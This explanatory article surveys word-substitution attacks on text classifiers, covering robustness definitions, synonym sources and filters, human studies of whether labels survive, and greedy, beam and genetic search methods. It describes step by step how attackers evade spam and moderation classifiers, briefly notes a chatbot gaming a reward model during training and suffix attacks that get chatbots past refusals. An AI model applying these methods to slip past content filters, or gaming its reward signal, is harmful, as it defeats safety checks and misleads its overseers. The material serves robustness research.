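# Word-substitution attacks on text classifiers: continuous and discrete robustness

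## What is a word-substitution attack on a text classifier?

A word-substitution attack replaces words in a text with similar words until a program that sorts texts into categories gives a wrong answer. For *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to separate positive film reviews from negative ones. The network correctly labelled a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but it labelled the same review positive when "found" was changed to "discovered". A human reader would hardly notice the difference, and would certainly not take the second version for praise. Few of the errors that the researchers provoked in this network involved borderline reviews. In 92% of the errors, the network had given the correct label a probability above 70% before the change.

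A classifier is robust, in the standard sense, if its answer stays the same under every change that the rules permit. Researchers define this in two ways. The discrete definition covers only texts made of real words, while the continuous definition covers the numbers that a network computes with in place of words, including numbers that correspond to no word.

### From words to a label

A text classifier takes in a text and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" and "not spam". Typically it computes a score for each label, turns the scores into probabilities and returns the label with the highest one. (Researchers call the raw scores logits.)

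*ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on content moderation, describes several text classifiers that platforms use to catch abusive or dangerous text. One is Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, which checks both what users write and what AI systems write back. General-purpose language models can do the same job from a written instruction, without special training, and people use them to detect spam and hate speech. Reward models are similar. They rate the quality of a chatbot's answer with a single number, and developers then train the chatbot to get higher ratings. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that the chatbot acts as an attacker during this training, because the training favours any wording that scores well, whether or not the answer deserves the score.

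All of these systems do arithmetic, so the words must first be turned into numbers. An embedding gives every word in the vocabulary its own vector, a list of *d* numbers. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, write it as 𝓔: 𝒱 → ℝᵈ, where 𝒱 is the vocabulary. A text of *l* words then becomes *l* × *d* numbers. Jia and colleagues started from vectors of 300 numbers per word, so a 100-word review becomes 30,000 numbers, which the network takes as input.

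The simplest classifier in the study averages the word vectors of a review and passes the average through a small network to get one score. Replacing one word in a 100-word review shifts the average by a hundredth of the difference between the old vector and the new one. Each shift is small, but the attacker chooses its direction, and ten or fifteen shifts in the same direction add up. The network that failed on "discovered" was a more elaborate convolutional one, which processes short runs of neighbouring words before it averages. In both designs, "found" and "discovered" are different vectors, and the classifier treats them similarly only to the extent that the vectors are close together and the network responds smoothly to the difference between them.

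### What distance means

Embeddings usually come from training on large bodies of text, and words that appear in similar contexts end up near each other. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, give the example of "lettuce", which one expects to find near "salad" but not near "train". Synonyms appear in similar contexts, but so do many opposites. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, looked up the nearest neighbours of "good" in an ordinarily trained film-review classifier and found "bad" among them, presumably because both adjectives go with the same nouns.

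A norm measures how near two vectors are by assigning a length to the difference between them. Two norms matter for this subject. Suppose one word has the vector (1, 2) and another has (4, 6), so their difference is (3, 4).

- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length: √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- The L∞ norm is the largest single entry, ignoring signs: 4.

The ε-ball of an embedded text is the set of all vectors within distance ε of it. For vectors of two numbers, the ball is a disc under the L2 norm and a square under the L∞ norm, which lets each number change by up to ε regardless of the other. For long vectors, the two norms can give very different lengths for the same change. If each of 10,000 numbers changes by 0.01, the change has an L∞ length of 0.01 but an L2 length of 1, so a value of ε means little unless the norm is also given.

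### The attack as a game

A word-substitution attack starts from an original text whose correct label is known. The perturbation set contains every text that the attacker is allowed to produce from the original. The attacker picks one of these texts, and the attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels it.

In the version that Jia and colleagues use, each word has its own list of permitted replacements, which includes the word itself, and the attacker may change any number of words. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) also limits the number of changes, to at most 20% of the words in a film review. The replacements must preserve the correct label, because otherwise a changed prediction might not be a mistake. Changing "worse" to "better" in the review above would change the correct label, so the classifier should change its prediction.

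A sentence of twenty words with five options for each word has 5²⁰ versions, about 95 trillion, and the attacker needs the classifier to get only one of them wrong. How hard it is to find such a version depends on what the attacker can observe. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues sort attackers by what they can observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST (2025).

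A white-box attacker knows the whole system and can compute gradients. A gradient measures how fast the classifier's error grows as each input number changes, which helps the attacker find the words most worth replacing. HotFlip, an early attack that Tamber and colleagues still use as a test, chooses replacements this way.

A score-based attacker can only send texts to the classifier and read the scores it returns. Singh and colleagues work under this restriction. Their program tries replacements and favours those that narrow the gap between the correct label's score and the wrong label's score, so the scores show progress long before the label changes.

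A label-only attacker sees only the classifier's final answer. This makes the attack much harder, because most changes leave the label unchanged, but it is close to the position of somebody probing a spam filter from outside. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) presents a synonym attack for this setting. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, also assume that the attacker may not know which language model the service uses. An attacker with so little information can build the attack on a different model and hope that it carries over, which according to NIST it often does when the two models have learned similar boundaries between the labels.

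White-box access is a strong assumption, and few real attackers have it. NIST explains that the reason to study it is to test a system against the worst case. Robustness depends on whether the perturbation set contains a text that the classifier gets wrong, not on what the attacker knows. The attacker's knowledge affects only the chance of finding such a text.

Word substitution is one of several ways to edit a text in an attack. Character attacks add typos or swap letters. Sentence attacks paraphrase the text or insert an extra sentence. Suffix attacks append a string of words or word fragments, often meaningless, and are best known for getting chatbots to answer requests they should refuse.

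### Four accuracy figures

Studies of these attacks report four different measures of accuracy, and it is easy to mix them up.

- Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test texts that the classifier labels correctly.
- Robust accuracy is the share of test texts that it labels correctly under every permitted change.
- Accuracy under attack is the share of texts that it still labels correctly after a particular attack has run.
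- Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which a method proves that no permitted change causes an error.

Except for very short texts, nobody can compute robust accuracy by checking every version one at a time, but the last two figures bound it from above and below. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test reviews right. An attack that keeps to the rules finds a misclassified version of 30 of those, leaving 60, and a proof method certifies 40. Robust accuracy is then between 40% and 60%. For each of the other 20 reviews, either the attack missed a misclassified version or the proof method was too crude to certify the review, and we can't tell which from these figures alone.

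The reported accuracy also depends on which texts are counted. Alzantot and colleagues, and Sultana and colleagues, attack only texts that the classifier originally labelled correctly, while Singh and colleagues define accuracy over the whole test set. In the example above, the first convention gives 60 out of 90, or 67%, and the second gives 60%.

Accuracy under attack also depends heavily on how good the attack is. The spam classifier in *Evasion Attacks* (2026) mostly held up against mild substitutions, changes in spacing and a short harmless phrase, but the paper rightly does not claim that it would hold up against other manipulation. Sultana and colleagues ran an older attack, built from typos, synonyms and blind paraphrase, against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on five datasets, and it succeeded at most 1.15% of the time. Their own attack, which uses language models to analyze why the classifier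 gave its answer and rewrite the text accordingly, succeeded on GPT-4o between 47% and 97% of the time. The older attack alone would have made these classifiers look almost invulnerable. The two attacks have different perturbation sets, though, because the newer one rewrites text more freely than a word-substitution attack may.

### From pixels to words

NIST dates attacks of this kind to 1988, and in 2004 two groups of researchers showed that altered messages could fool simple spam filters. But the ideas that now dominate the field came from image classification. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image *x* that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change *r*, measured by the L2 norm, that would make the network assign that label to *x* + *r*.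 For every network and image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) limits how much each pixel can change, which bounds the L∞ norm of the change. The paper's reason is that image files often store a pixel in 8 bits and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range from dark to bright. If no pixel changes by more than the file format would discard, the picture is for practical purposes the same, and its label should be too.

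They also explained why such tiny changes can matter. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of *n* pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. With 100,000 pixels, *m* = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the total rises by 7. The effect grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each one stays too small to see.

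Every point in the ε-ball around an image is also a possible image (give or take rounding), and for small ε people cannot tell it from the original. By contrast, there is no word a hundredth of the way from "found" to "discovered", and a reader can see every substitution, however apt. Alzantot and colleagues considered treating the word vectors as the input and perturbing those instead, but rejected the idea because it assumes that readers will not notice when every word is replaced by a neighbour in the embedding space.

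Miyato and colleagues had perturbed the word vectors two years earlier, but to improve a classifier's performance on ordinary text. They said they did not intend the method as a defence, because a perturbed vector does not correspond to any word and an attacker presumably cannot access the embedding layer.

Researchers nonetheless kept the comparison with images, and it has some merit. Jia and colleagues liken their setting to the L∞ setting, since the attacker may change every word a little, just as an image attacker may change every pixel a little. Working with vectors is also practical because gradients and bounds apply directly to a continuous region, whereas anyone working with real words has to deal with those 95 trillion sentences. However, the ε-ball consists almost entirely of points that no one could ever type. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska argue that much of the field still adopted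 the image definition as its default, and that it fits language badly.

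## Which replacement words are allowed, and do they keep the meaning?

A word-substitution attack can replace each word only with words from a given list. For a text *x* of *L* words, the substitution set *S*(*x*, *i*) contains the words allowed at position *i*, including the original word. The perturbation set is the product of these *L* sets, so it contains every text formed by choosing one allowed word for each position. Jia and colleagues give all these texts the label of the original. This assumes that the allowed substitutions preserve the label in English, which the definition does not guarantee.

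A substitution budget shrinks the perturbation set. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, write the budget as a limit *R* on the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. If each of a text's *L* words has *m* replacements besides itself, there are C(*L*, *k*) × *m*ᵏ texts with exactly *k* words changed, where C(*L*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose the *k* positions and *m*ᵏ is the number of ways to fill them. The size of the perturbation set is the sum of these counts from *k* = 0 to *k* = *R*. The sentence of twenty words with five options each, so *m* = 4, has 95 trillion versions without a budget, but 81 with a budget of one, 3,121 with two and 76,081 with three.

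Actual synonym lists are often shorter than that. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) used single sentences from film reviews. Each test sentence had at most 49 versions with one substitution, 674 with two and 5,136 with three, so a computer could check them all.

### Where the replacements come from

A thesaurus is an obvious source of replacement words. WordNet, a lexical database of English, groups a word's synonyms by sense, but the PWWS attack accepts synonyms from any sense. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) illustrates the problem with the review "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for that sense. PWWS also accepts "urge" and "advocate", which WordNet lists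 under the sense in which a travel agent recommends leaving early.

The PPDB database, which Huang and colleagues used, collects English phrases that share a translation in another language. HowNet, another database, describes each word sense by a few basic units of meaning, called sememes, and the PSO attack treats words with the same sememes as interchangeable.

Embeddings supply neighbours for almost any word, but an ordinary embedding puts "bad" close to "good". Counter-fitting (*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, 2016) corrects this after the embedding is trained. It uses lists of synonyms and antonyms to move the vectors of synonyms closer together and those of antonyms further apart. It is also meant to preserve the original distances between words, so that a word's neighbours move with it (*Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual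 and Cross-Lingual Constraints*, 2017).

Attacks usually measure closeness in the counter-fitted space by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. This measure ignores the vectors' lengths. For example, (1, 2) and (4, 6) are 5 apart in the L2 norm, but their cosine similarity is 0.99 because they point in nearly the same direction. In a counter-fitted space, perfect synonyms should have a similarity of 1 and perfect antonyms should have a similarity of 0. TextFooler, a widely used attack from Jin, Jin and colleagues' *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), considers the 50 nearest neighbours of each word.

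The remaining source is a masked language model such as BERT, a network trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. An attack can hide a word and take the model's top predictions, or leave the word visible and take the alternatives that the model ranks highest for its position. BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE all use one of these methods. The predicted words fit the sentence but may not keep the original meaning. For example, "wonderful" and "terrible" fit equally well into "the film was ___".

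Chiang and Lee checked how many of the proposed words are really synonyms. They first examined 4,140 texts that PWWS had produced to fool a news-topic classifier. Of the 26,600 replacements in these texts, about 20% were synonyms in the right sense and 75% in some other sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as a verb in a different tense. For the other sources, they took words that TextFooler had replaced in news texts, collected 30 candidates for each and looked these up in WordNet. The averages were as follows.

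| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted neighbours | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The counts probably understate how many replacements are acceptable, because WordNet's synonym groups are narrow, software assigned the senses, and nobody rated the words in the last column. A replacement that isn't a synonym can also leave the correct label unchanged. For example, a report on a football match is still sports news if "urge" replaces "recommend". But with 27 or more of 30 candidates outside every recognised relation, the quality of the final text depends heavily on how the attack filters them.

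### Filters

Attacks combine several kinds of filter.

- A part-of-speech filter lets a noun replace only a noun, an adverb only an adverb, and so on. Huang and colleagues used one, and it let "aloud" replace "loudly" in a review complaining that a film "fails loudly in execution". The classifier then called the review positive.
- A word-similarity filter sets a minimum cosine similarity between the old word and the new one, 0.5 in TextFooler and 0.8 in the work of Ye and colleagues.
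- A language-model filter uses a model that assigns a probability to any text. It rejects a replacement that lowers the logarithm of this probability by more than a set amount, which removes most nonsense.
- A sentence-similarity filter turns the old and new passages into one vector each, usually with a network called the Universal Sentence Encoder, and compares the two vectors. The minimum cosine similarity is 0.936 in BAE, 0.878 in TextFooler and only 0.2 in BERT-Attack.
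- A grammar checker, usually the open-source program LanguageTool, rejects replacements that introduce errors.

Chiang and Lee tested three of these and found all of them weak. They measured how well word similarity separates right-sense synonyms from each kind of bad replacement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.98 against antonyms, as expected in an embedding space built to push antonyms apart, and 0.90 against random common words. It scored only 0.63 against synonyms of the wrong sense. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.43, worse than guessing, because forms like "recommends" lie closer to "recommend" than synonyms like "commend" do. Raising the similarity threshold therefore favours ungrammatical forms over real synonyms.

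Sentence similarity was no more reliable. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words of a news text with antonyms, the similarity score fell about as slowly as it did with synonyms. Even with random common words, the score stayed at roughly 0.8 or above, close to the thresholds that many attacks use. The encoder seems to respond mainly to how many words two passages share. Chiang and Lee also tested the grammar checker LanguageTool by deliberately making an average of 4.37 verbs per text ungrammatical, and it reported 0.97 errors.

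*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) deliberately attacks a filter by swapping in antonyms while keeping the sentence vector as close to the original as possible. An ordinary attack gets a similar result unintentionally, because it tries many replacements and keeps those that pass the filters and fool the classifier. A filter that makes few mistakes on typical sentences can therefore still make many on the sentences an attack returns.

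### Fixing the lists to the original text

To define the allowed substitutions, Jia and colleagues started from the rules of Alzantot and colleagues. Each word *w* has a list *N*(*w*) of its eight nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted vector space, minus any beyond a fixed L2 distance. A neighbour enters the substitution set *S*(*x*, *i*) only if it also passes a language-model filter, so the same word can have different substitution sets in different sentences. They used the counter-fitted vectors only to build the lists and gave the classifier different word vectors. During training, they dropped the language-model filter and required the network to be robust to every substitution in *N*(*w*).

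The original attack replaced words one at a time and recomputed the neighbours and language-model scores after each replacement. Changing one word could therefore permit or forbid changes to others, so the perturbation set had no simple description. A word could also change several times, each time into a neighbour of its latest version, and drift away from its original meaning. Jia and colleagues compute all the lists of allowed replacements once, from the unmodified text, and let each word change only once. The perturbation set is then the product of the choices for each word. For reviews in IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, the set has a median size of 10³¹ texts and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

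Drift had a large effect in TextFooler too. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) noticed in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that the program compared each new text with the previous version instead of the original. Its threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.878, corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees, so three permitted steps in the same direction can add up to 86 degrees, which leaves almost no similarity. When Hauser and colleagues compared each new text with the original and kept the same threshold, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85% to 25% on news texts and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

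Chains of neighbours also rule out the simple defence of giving all words that can replace each other one shared vector, so that no substitution could change the classifier's answer. If *a* can become *b* and *b* can become *c*, all three need the same vector, even if *a* and *c* mean quite different things. Jia and colleagues worked out the resulting classes for a vocabulary of 50,000 words. One class contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so a film-review classifier built this way could not reliably tell positive reviews from negative ones. Of the remaining words, 24,389 had no neighbours, so an attacker could never replace them.

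Lists of the eight nearest words need not be mutual, since a word in a crowded region can be the nearest neighbour of an isolated word without having the isolated word on its own list. Ye and colleagues instead list every word above the similarity threshold, which makes the relation mutual, but a chain of neighbours can still connect two words that are not neighbours of each other.

### Do the labels survive?

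Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves meaning, grammar and the label a person would give. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested TextFooler and the attack of Alzantot and colleagues in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They suspected that earlier studies had misled by asking whether two passages were "similar", because people tend to say yes when only a few words in a long passage differ. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed that an attack should average at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and Alzantot and colleagues' attack averaged 2.70. In one example, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT then classified the review as negative, which is a reasonable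 reading of the new text.

Hauser and colleagues showed crowd workers 100 single-word replacements in context from each of four attacks and asked them to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether the meaning had survived. In a trial run, many workers had accepted "good" and "bad" as equivalent, so the final instructions explained that fitting the same context was not enough. The average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree") for 24% of replacements from TextFooler, 13% from PWWS, 7% from BERT-Attack and 3% from BAE.

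An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted it as valid only if every replacement was valid. They estimated the share of valid attacks as

P(valid) ≈ Σ *p*(*i*) × *q*ⁱ,

where *p*(*i*) is the share of attacks that change *i* words and *q* is the share of single replacements that pass. With *q* = 0.24, an attack that changes one word is valid 24% of the time, but one that changes three words is valid only 1.4% of the time. Summed over all attacks, the estimate came to about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, hence the paper's headline that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

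That figure may be wrong, because raising *q* to the power *i* treats the replacements in a text as independent. Good replacements may well cluster, since some texts are easier to alter than others, and then the calculation would underestimate how many attacks that change several words are valid. If a quarter of the texts had only good replacements and the rest only bad ones, about a quarter of the attacks would be valid however many words they changed. Hauser and colleagues argue that the calculation gives an overestimate, because readers are less likely to accept a sentence after several changes, even if each would pass alone. Ratings of single replacements can't show whether the estimate is too low or too high.

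Replacements have to preserve only the correct label, not the full meaning. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested whether they do in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, using nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. They asked 378 people to label a mixture of original and altered texts, each up to 50 words long, as positive or negative. The participants gave the expected label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. They disagreed with the expected label on 28% of the altered texts, but also on 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for a drop of about 17 points.

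The average hides large differences between attacks.

| Attack | Texts given the expected label |
|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |
| PSO | 63.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| Faster genetic attack (Jia and colleagues) | 84.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% |
| IGA | 87.5% |
| Unmodified texts | 88.8% |

With two labels, 55% is barely better than the 50% expected from random guessing. The four best attacks all draw their replacements from counter-fitted neighbours, the source in which Chiang and Lee found no antonyms. For a task like sentiment classification, excluding antonyms may matter more than offering true synonyms.

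Dyrmishi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these four attacks and the original texts. This is encouraging for work that builds on Jia's lists, but the test was not very sensitive. Each participant labelled five altered texts, giving about 210 labels per attack and a standard error of about 2.5 points. At a 1% significance level, such a test can easily miss a real drop of four or five points. The genetic attack also never changed more than 20% of the words, whereas Jia and colleagues' perturbation set includes texts in which every replaceable word has changed. No one has asked people to label a fair sample of those texts.

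One study estimates that 4% of TextFooler's texts are valid and the other that 86% keep their label, but the two figures are compatible because they measure different things. A review can lose its exact meaning and much of its grammar and still be obviously hostile. Dyrmishi and colleagues saw this in their data, where participants rated how well TextFooler preserved meaning at only 2.47 out of 4. The 86% is the relevant figure for judging whether a classifier made a mistake, although it comes from sentiment classification alone and might be lower in tasks where a single noun decides the label.

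Participants also judged 60% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, against 21% of the originals. Rare words are probably part of the reason. On news texts, Hauser and colleagues found that the words TextFooler removed appeared a median of 736 times in the training data, while their replacements appeared a median of 18 times. A classifier has had little chance to learn such words, which may explain some of its errors better than any subtle flaw in how it processes sentences.

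Attacks published since then still rely on much the same filters. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, compared five label-only attacks on BERT and had ten volunteers label the altered film reviews. On IMDB, where reviews are about 215 words long, the volunteers gave the original label to between 87% and 91% of the texts from four attacks, and to 64% from the fifth. On a collection of reviews averaging 20 words, they did so for only 63% to 70%. GPT-4o also labelled texts, made with fewer queries, and gave the original label to 61% to 66% of the short reviews, compared with 91.5% before any changes. Guo and colleagues take the results as evidence that their own attack, the best of the five, preserves meaning, but close to a third of its short reviews still lost their original label. Short reviews may be more vulnerable because the verdict can depend on a single adjective, whereas a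 long review has plenty of other words to make it clear.

Language models may make such checks cheaper, though disagreement between people limits how precise the checks can be. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which studies attacks on language models rather than classifiers, compared a model judge with two people on 150 examples. It measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether two texts meant the same thing, κ was 0.68 between the model and one person, 0.64 between the model and the other, and 0.63 between the two people.

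Texts that no longer fit their original label after substitution distort every accuracy figure computed over the perturbation set. A classifier that correctly changes its prediction on such a text counts as fooled, while one that keeps the original label counts as robust. Even a classifier that labeled every text correctly would score below 100% on robust accuracy. A proof that the prediction is constant over the whole set would also prove that the classifier gets those texts wrong. A typical review has 10³¹ versions, so even a rare bad combination of words is enough to cause this.

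### Stricter filters, and attackers who can do without them

Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's filters to the thresholds at which raters agreed, on average, that meaning had survived. They raised the minimum cosine similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 for words and from 0.878 to 0.98 for sentences, and added LanguageTool. Ratings for the new texts rose to about 4, and people shown a mixture of real and altered texts could tell them apart 59% of the time, down from 69%. But across five datasets, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%. The word threshold caused most of this drop. Removing it raised success on Yelp reviews from 5% to 75%.

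Hauser and colleagues concluded that BERT is far more robust than the attack literature suggests. They also thought the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 were too strict, since these discard many replacements that raters had accepted. With thresholds of 0.8 for words and 0.90 for sentences, always measured from the original text, the attack success rate was still only 8% on news and 11% on Yelp.

Neither result rules out a real weakness in the classifiers. In one text that passed the strict filters of Morris and colleagues, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" switched BERT's answer from negative to positive, though any reader would still see the review as negative. Chiang and Lee object that many of the texts that pass the filters rely on wrong verb forms that LanguageTool overlooks, so even the low success rates may include ungrammatical texts. But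 a grammatical error does not make a negative review positive, so a classifier that changes its answer because of one has still made a mistake.

How much text quality matters depends on the attacker's goal. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, regards visible errors as a serious handicap in attacks on real systems and accepts them only in texts used to train more robust models. Dyrmishi and colleagues reason similarly about fake news and phishing, which must get past a filter and then convince a person. A phishing email in strange English may reach the inbox but fail to convince the reader.

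Other attackers have more tolerant readers. Morris and colleagues mention people who download pirated documents, who know that someone has altered the file to get it past a detector and don't mind as long as they can still read it. A spammer only needs to deliver some version of the sales pitch and doesn't have to preserve the meaning of any particular message. Such attackers can use typos, paraphrase and added text, so lists of near-synonyms cover only a small part of what they might do. If no person reads the text, as when a reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, awkward wording doesn't hurt the attack.

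## How does an attacker find a harmful combination of words, and how often does it work?

Once the substitution sets are fixed, the attacker still has to find a combination of replacements that changes the classifier's answer. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, treat this as an optimisation problem. Let *C*(*x*′) be the classifier's score for a wrong label on the text *x*′. The attacker wants to

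maximise *C*(*x*′), where *x*′ takes each word from its substitution set *S*(*x*, *i*) and differs from *x* in at most *R* positions.

The attack succeeds if the score gets high enough that the classifier picks the wrong label. The perturbation set is finite, so an attacker could in principle score every text in it. This is practical when at most two or three words can be changed, but a 100-word text with four replacements for each word has about 6 × 10³² versions with exactly 20 words changed.

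Lei and colleagues proved that finding the most harmful combination of words is NP-hard in general. A fast method that solved every case would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof uses one of these, subset sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. For example, given the list 3, 5, 8 and 14 and the target 16, the answer is yes, because 3 + 5 + 8 = 16. This problem can be turned into an attack on a text with one word per number, where each word's vector is its number and each word has one replacement whose vector is zero. Keeping a word keeps its number in the sum, and replacing the word removes it. If the wrong label's score rises as the sum gets closer to 16, an attacker who can always find the text with the highest score can also solve subset sum.

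The function to minimise in this example is the squared distance from 16. It is convex (bowl-shaped) and would be trivial to minimise over continuous numbers. The problem is hard only because each word must take one of two fixed values. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though, and a typical film review may be easy to attack.

### Changing one word at a time

Most attacks are greedy, meaning they make the change that looks best at the moment and don't reconsider it. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) describes a standard version for an attacker who can see the classifier's probabilities.

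1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls.
2. Take the word with the largest drop and try its WordNet synonyms, starting with the most similar.
3. Stop if the label changes. Otherwise keep the synonym that lowered the probability most and go on to the next most important word.

TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack follow the same general plan but get their replacement words from different sources. The first step takes one query per word, so the attacker makes 215 queries on an average IMDB review before replacing anything. Belde and colleagues reduce this number by first deleting whole sentences or segments to find the one that matters most, then searching only that one. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, this reduced the average number of queries on IMDB from 425 to 362, with almost no drop in the success rate. Against Llama 3, none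 of their variants saved more than 15 queries out of 430.

### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

Greedy search does well when the benefit of one replacement doesn't depend on making another. To make this precise, let *f*(*A*) be the highest score the attacker can reach by changing only words at the positions in a set *A*. The function *f* is submodular if

*f*(*A* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*A*) ≥ *f*(*B* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*B*)

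whenever *B* contains all of *A* and position *i* is not in *B*. In other words, permission to change word *i* is worth at least as much when the attacker can change few other words as when the attacker can change many. Economists would call this diminishing returns.

Also, *f* never falls as the set grows, because the attacker can always leave a word alone. For a submodular function with this property, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible rise in the score. Adding the best *R* positions would close the gap between the current score and the highest achievable one, so by diminishing returns at least one of them closes at least 1/*R* of the gap alone. Each greedy step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/*R* of the gap, and after *R* steps at most (1 − 1/*R*)ᴿ remains, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%.

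Achieving 63% of the largest possible rise may not be enough to change the label. If the label changes after a rise of 0.5 and the best combination achieves 0.6, the guarantee ensures a rise of only 0.38. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker reconsiders all the replacements at the chosen positions at every step, whereas the usual greedy attack keeps each replacement once it is made.

Lei and colleagues give conditions under which two simplified kinds of network have a submodular *f*.

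- The first is a convolutional network that applies several filters to separate windows of words, keeps each filter's highest value and adds these up with non-negative weights. The windows must not overlap, and no permitted replacement may lower any filter's output. Returns diminish because a second word adds nothing to a filter unless it beats the maximum that the first word has already raised.
- The second is a recurrent network, which reads the text word by word and carries a single number from each step to the next. Its weights must be positive, and its activation function must rise ever more slowly as its input grows.

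Few real classifiers come close to this. The recurrent network that Lei and colleagues attacked in their experiments has 512 hidden units instead of one. They also proved nothing about transformers, the family that includes BERT and today's large language models.

### A harmful pair that greedy search misses

For example, a classifier correctly labels the three-word review "tired clumsy drama" as negative. The attacker can change "tired" to "weary", "clumsy" to "awkward" and "drama" to "play", but can make at most two of these changes. The classifier has one filter and windows of two words. The first window holds "tired clumsy", and the second holds "drama" and a blank. The score for "positive" is the higher of the two window totals, and the label changes if this score exceeds 5.

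Suppose "tired" and "clumsy" each contribute 0 and their replacements each contribute 3, while "drama" contributes 2 and "play" contributes 4.

| Text | First window | Second window | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| tired clumsy drama | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| weary clumsy drama | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| tired awkward drama | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| tired clumsy play | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| weary clumsy play | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| tired awkward play | 3 | 4 | 4 |
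| weary awkward drama | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Greedy search changes "drama" first because that single change raises the score most. Neither remaining change then raises the score above 4, so the search fails, although "weary awkward drama" would have changed the label. Greedy search raises the score by 2, which is 50% of the best possible rise of 4 and less than the guaranteed 63%.

The example satisfies the conditions that Lei and colleagues state for convolutional networks, so it is also a counterexample to their theorem. Their proof covers windows of one word and then treats longer windows as essentially the same. That is right if the attacker replaces a whole window at once. But if the attacker changes words one at a time, two words in the same window can reinforce each other, and then returns increase. In the example, changing "clumsy" raises the score by 1 on its own and by 3 after "tired" has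 changed.

An attacker can avoid this trap with beam search, which keeps the best few texts at each step and extends all of them. With a beam of two, the search would keep "tired clumsy play" and one of the texts that score 3, and it would find the harmful pair at the next step.

### Breeding texts

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts and combines them. Alzantot and colleagues start with 60 copies of the original and make one replacement in each. The program picks a word at random, favouring words with many neighbours, and shortlists up to four substitutes that fit the context. It then chooses the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

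If none of the 60 texts fools the classifier, the program creates a new generation from the best text, unchanged, and 59 children. For each child, it picks two parents at random, favoring higher-scoring texts, and takes each word from either parent with equal probability. It then makes one more word replacement in the child. The search stops after at most 20 generations.

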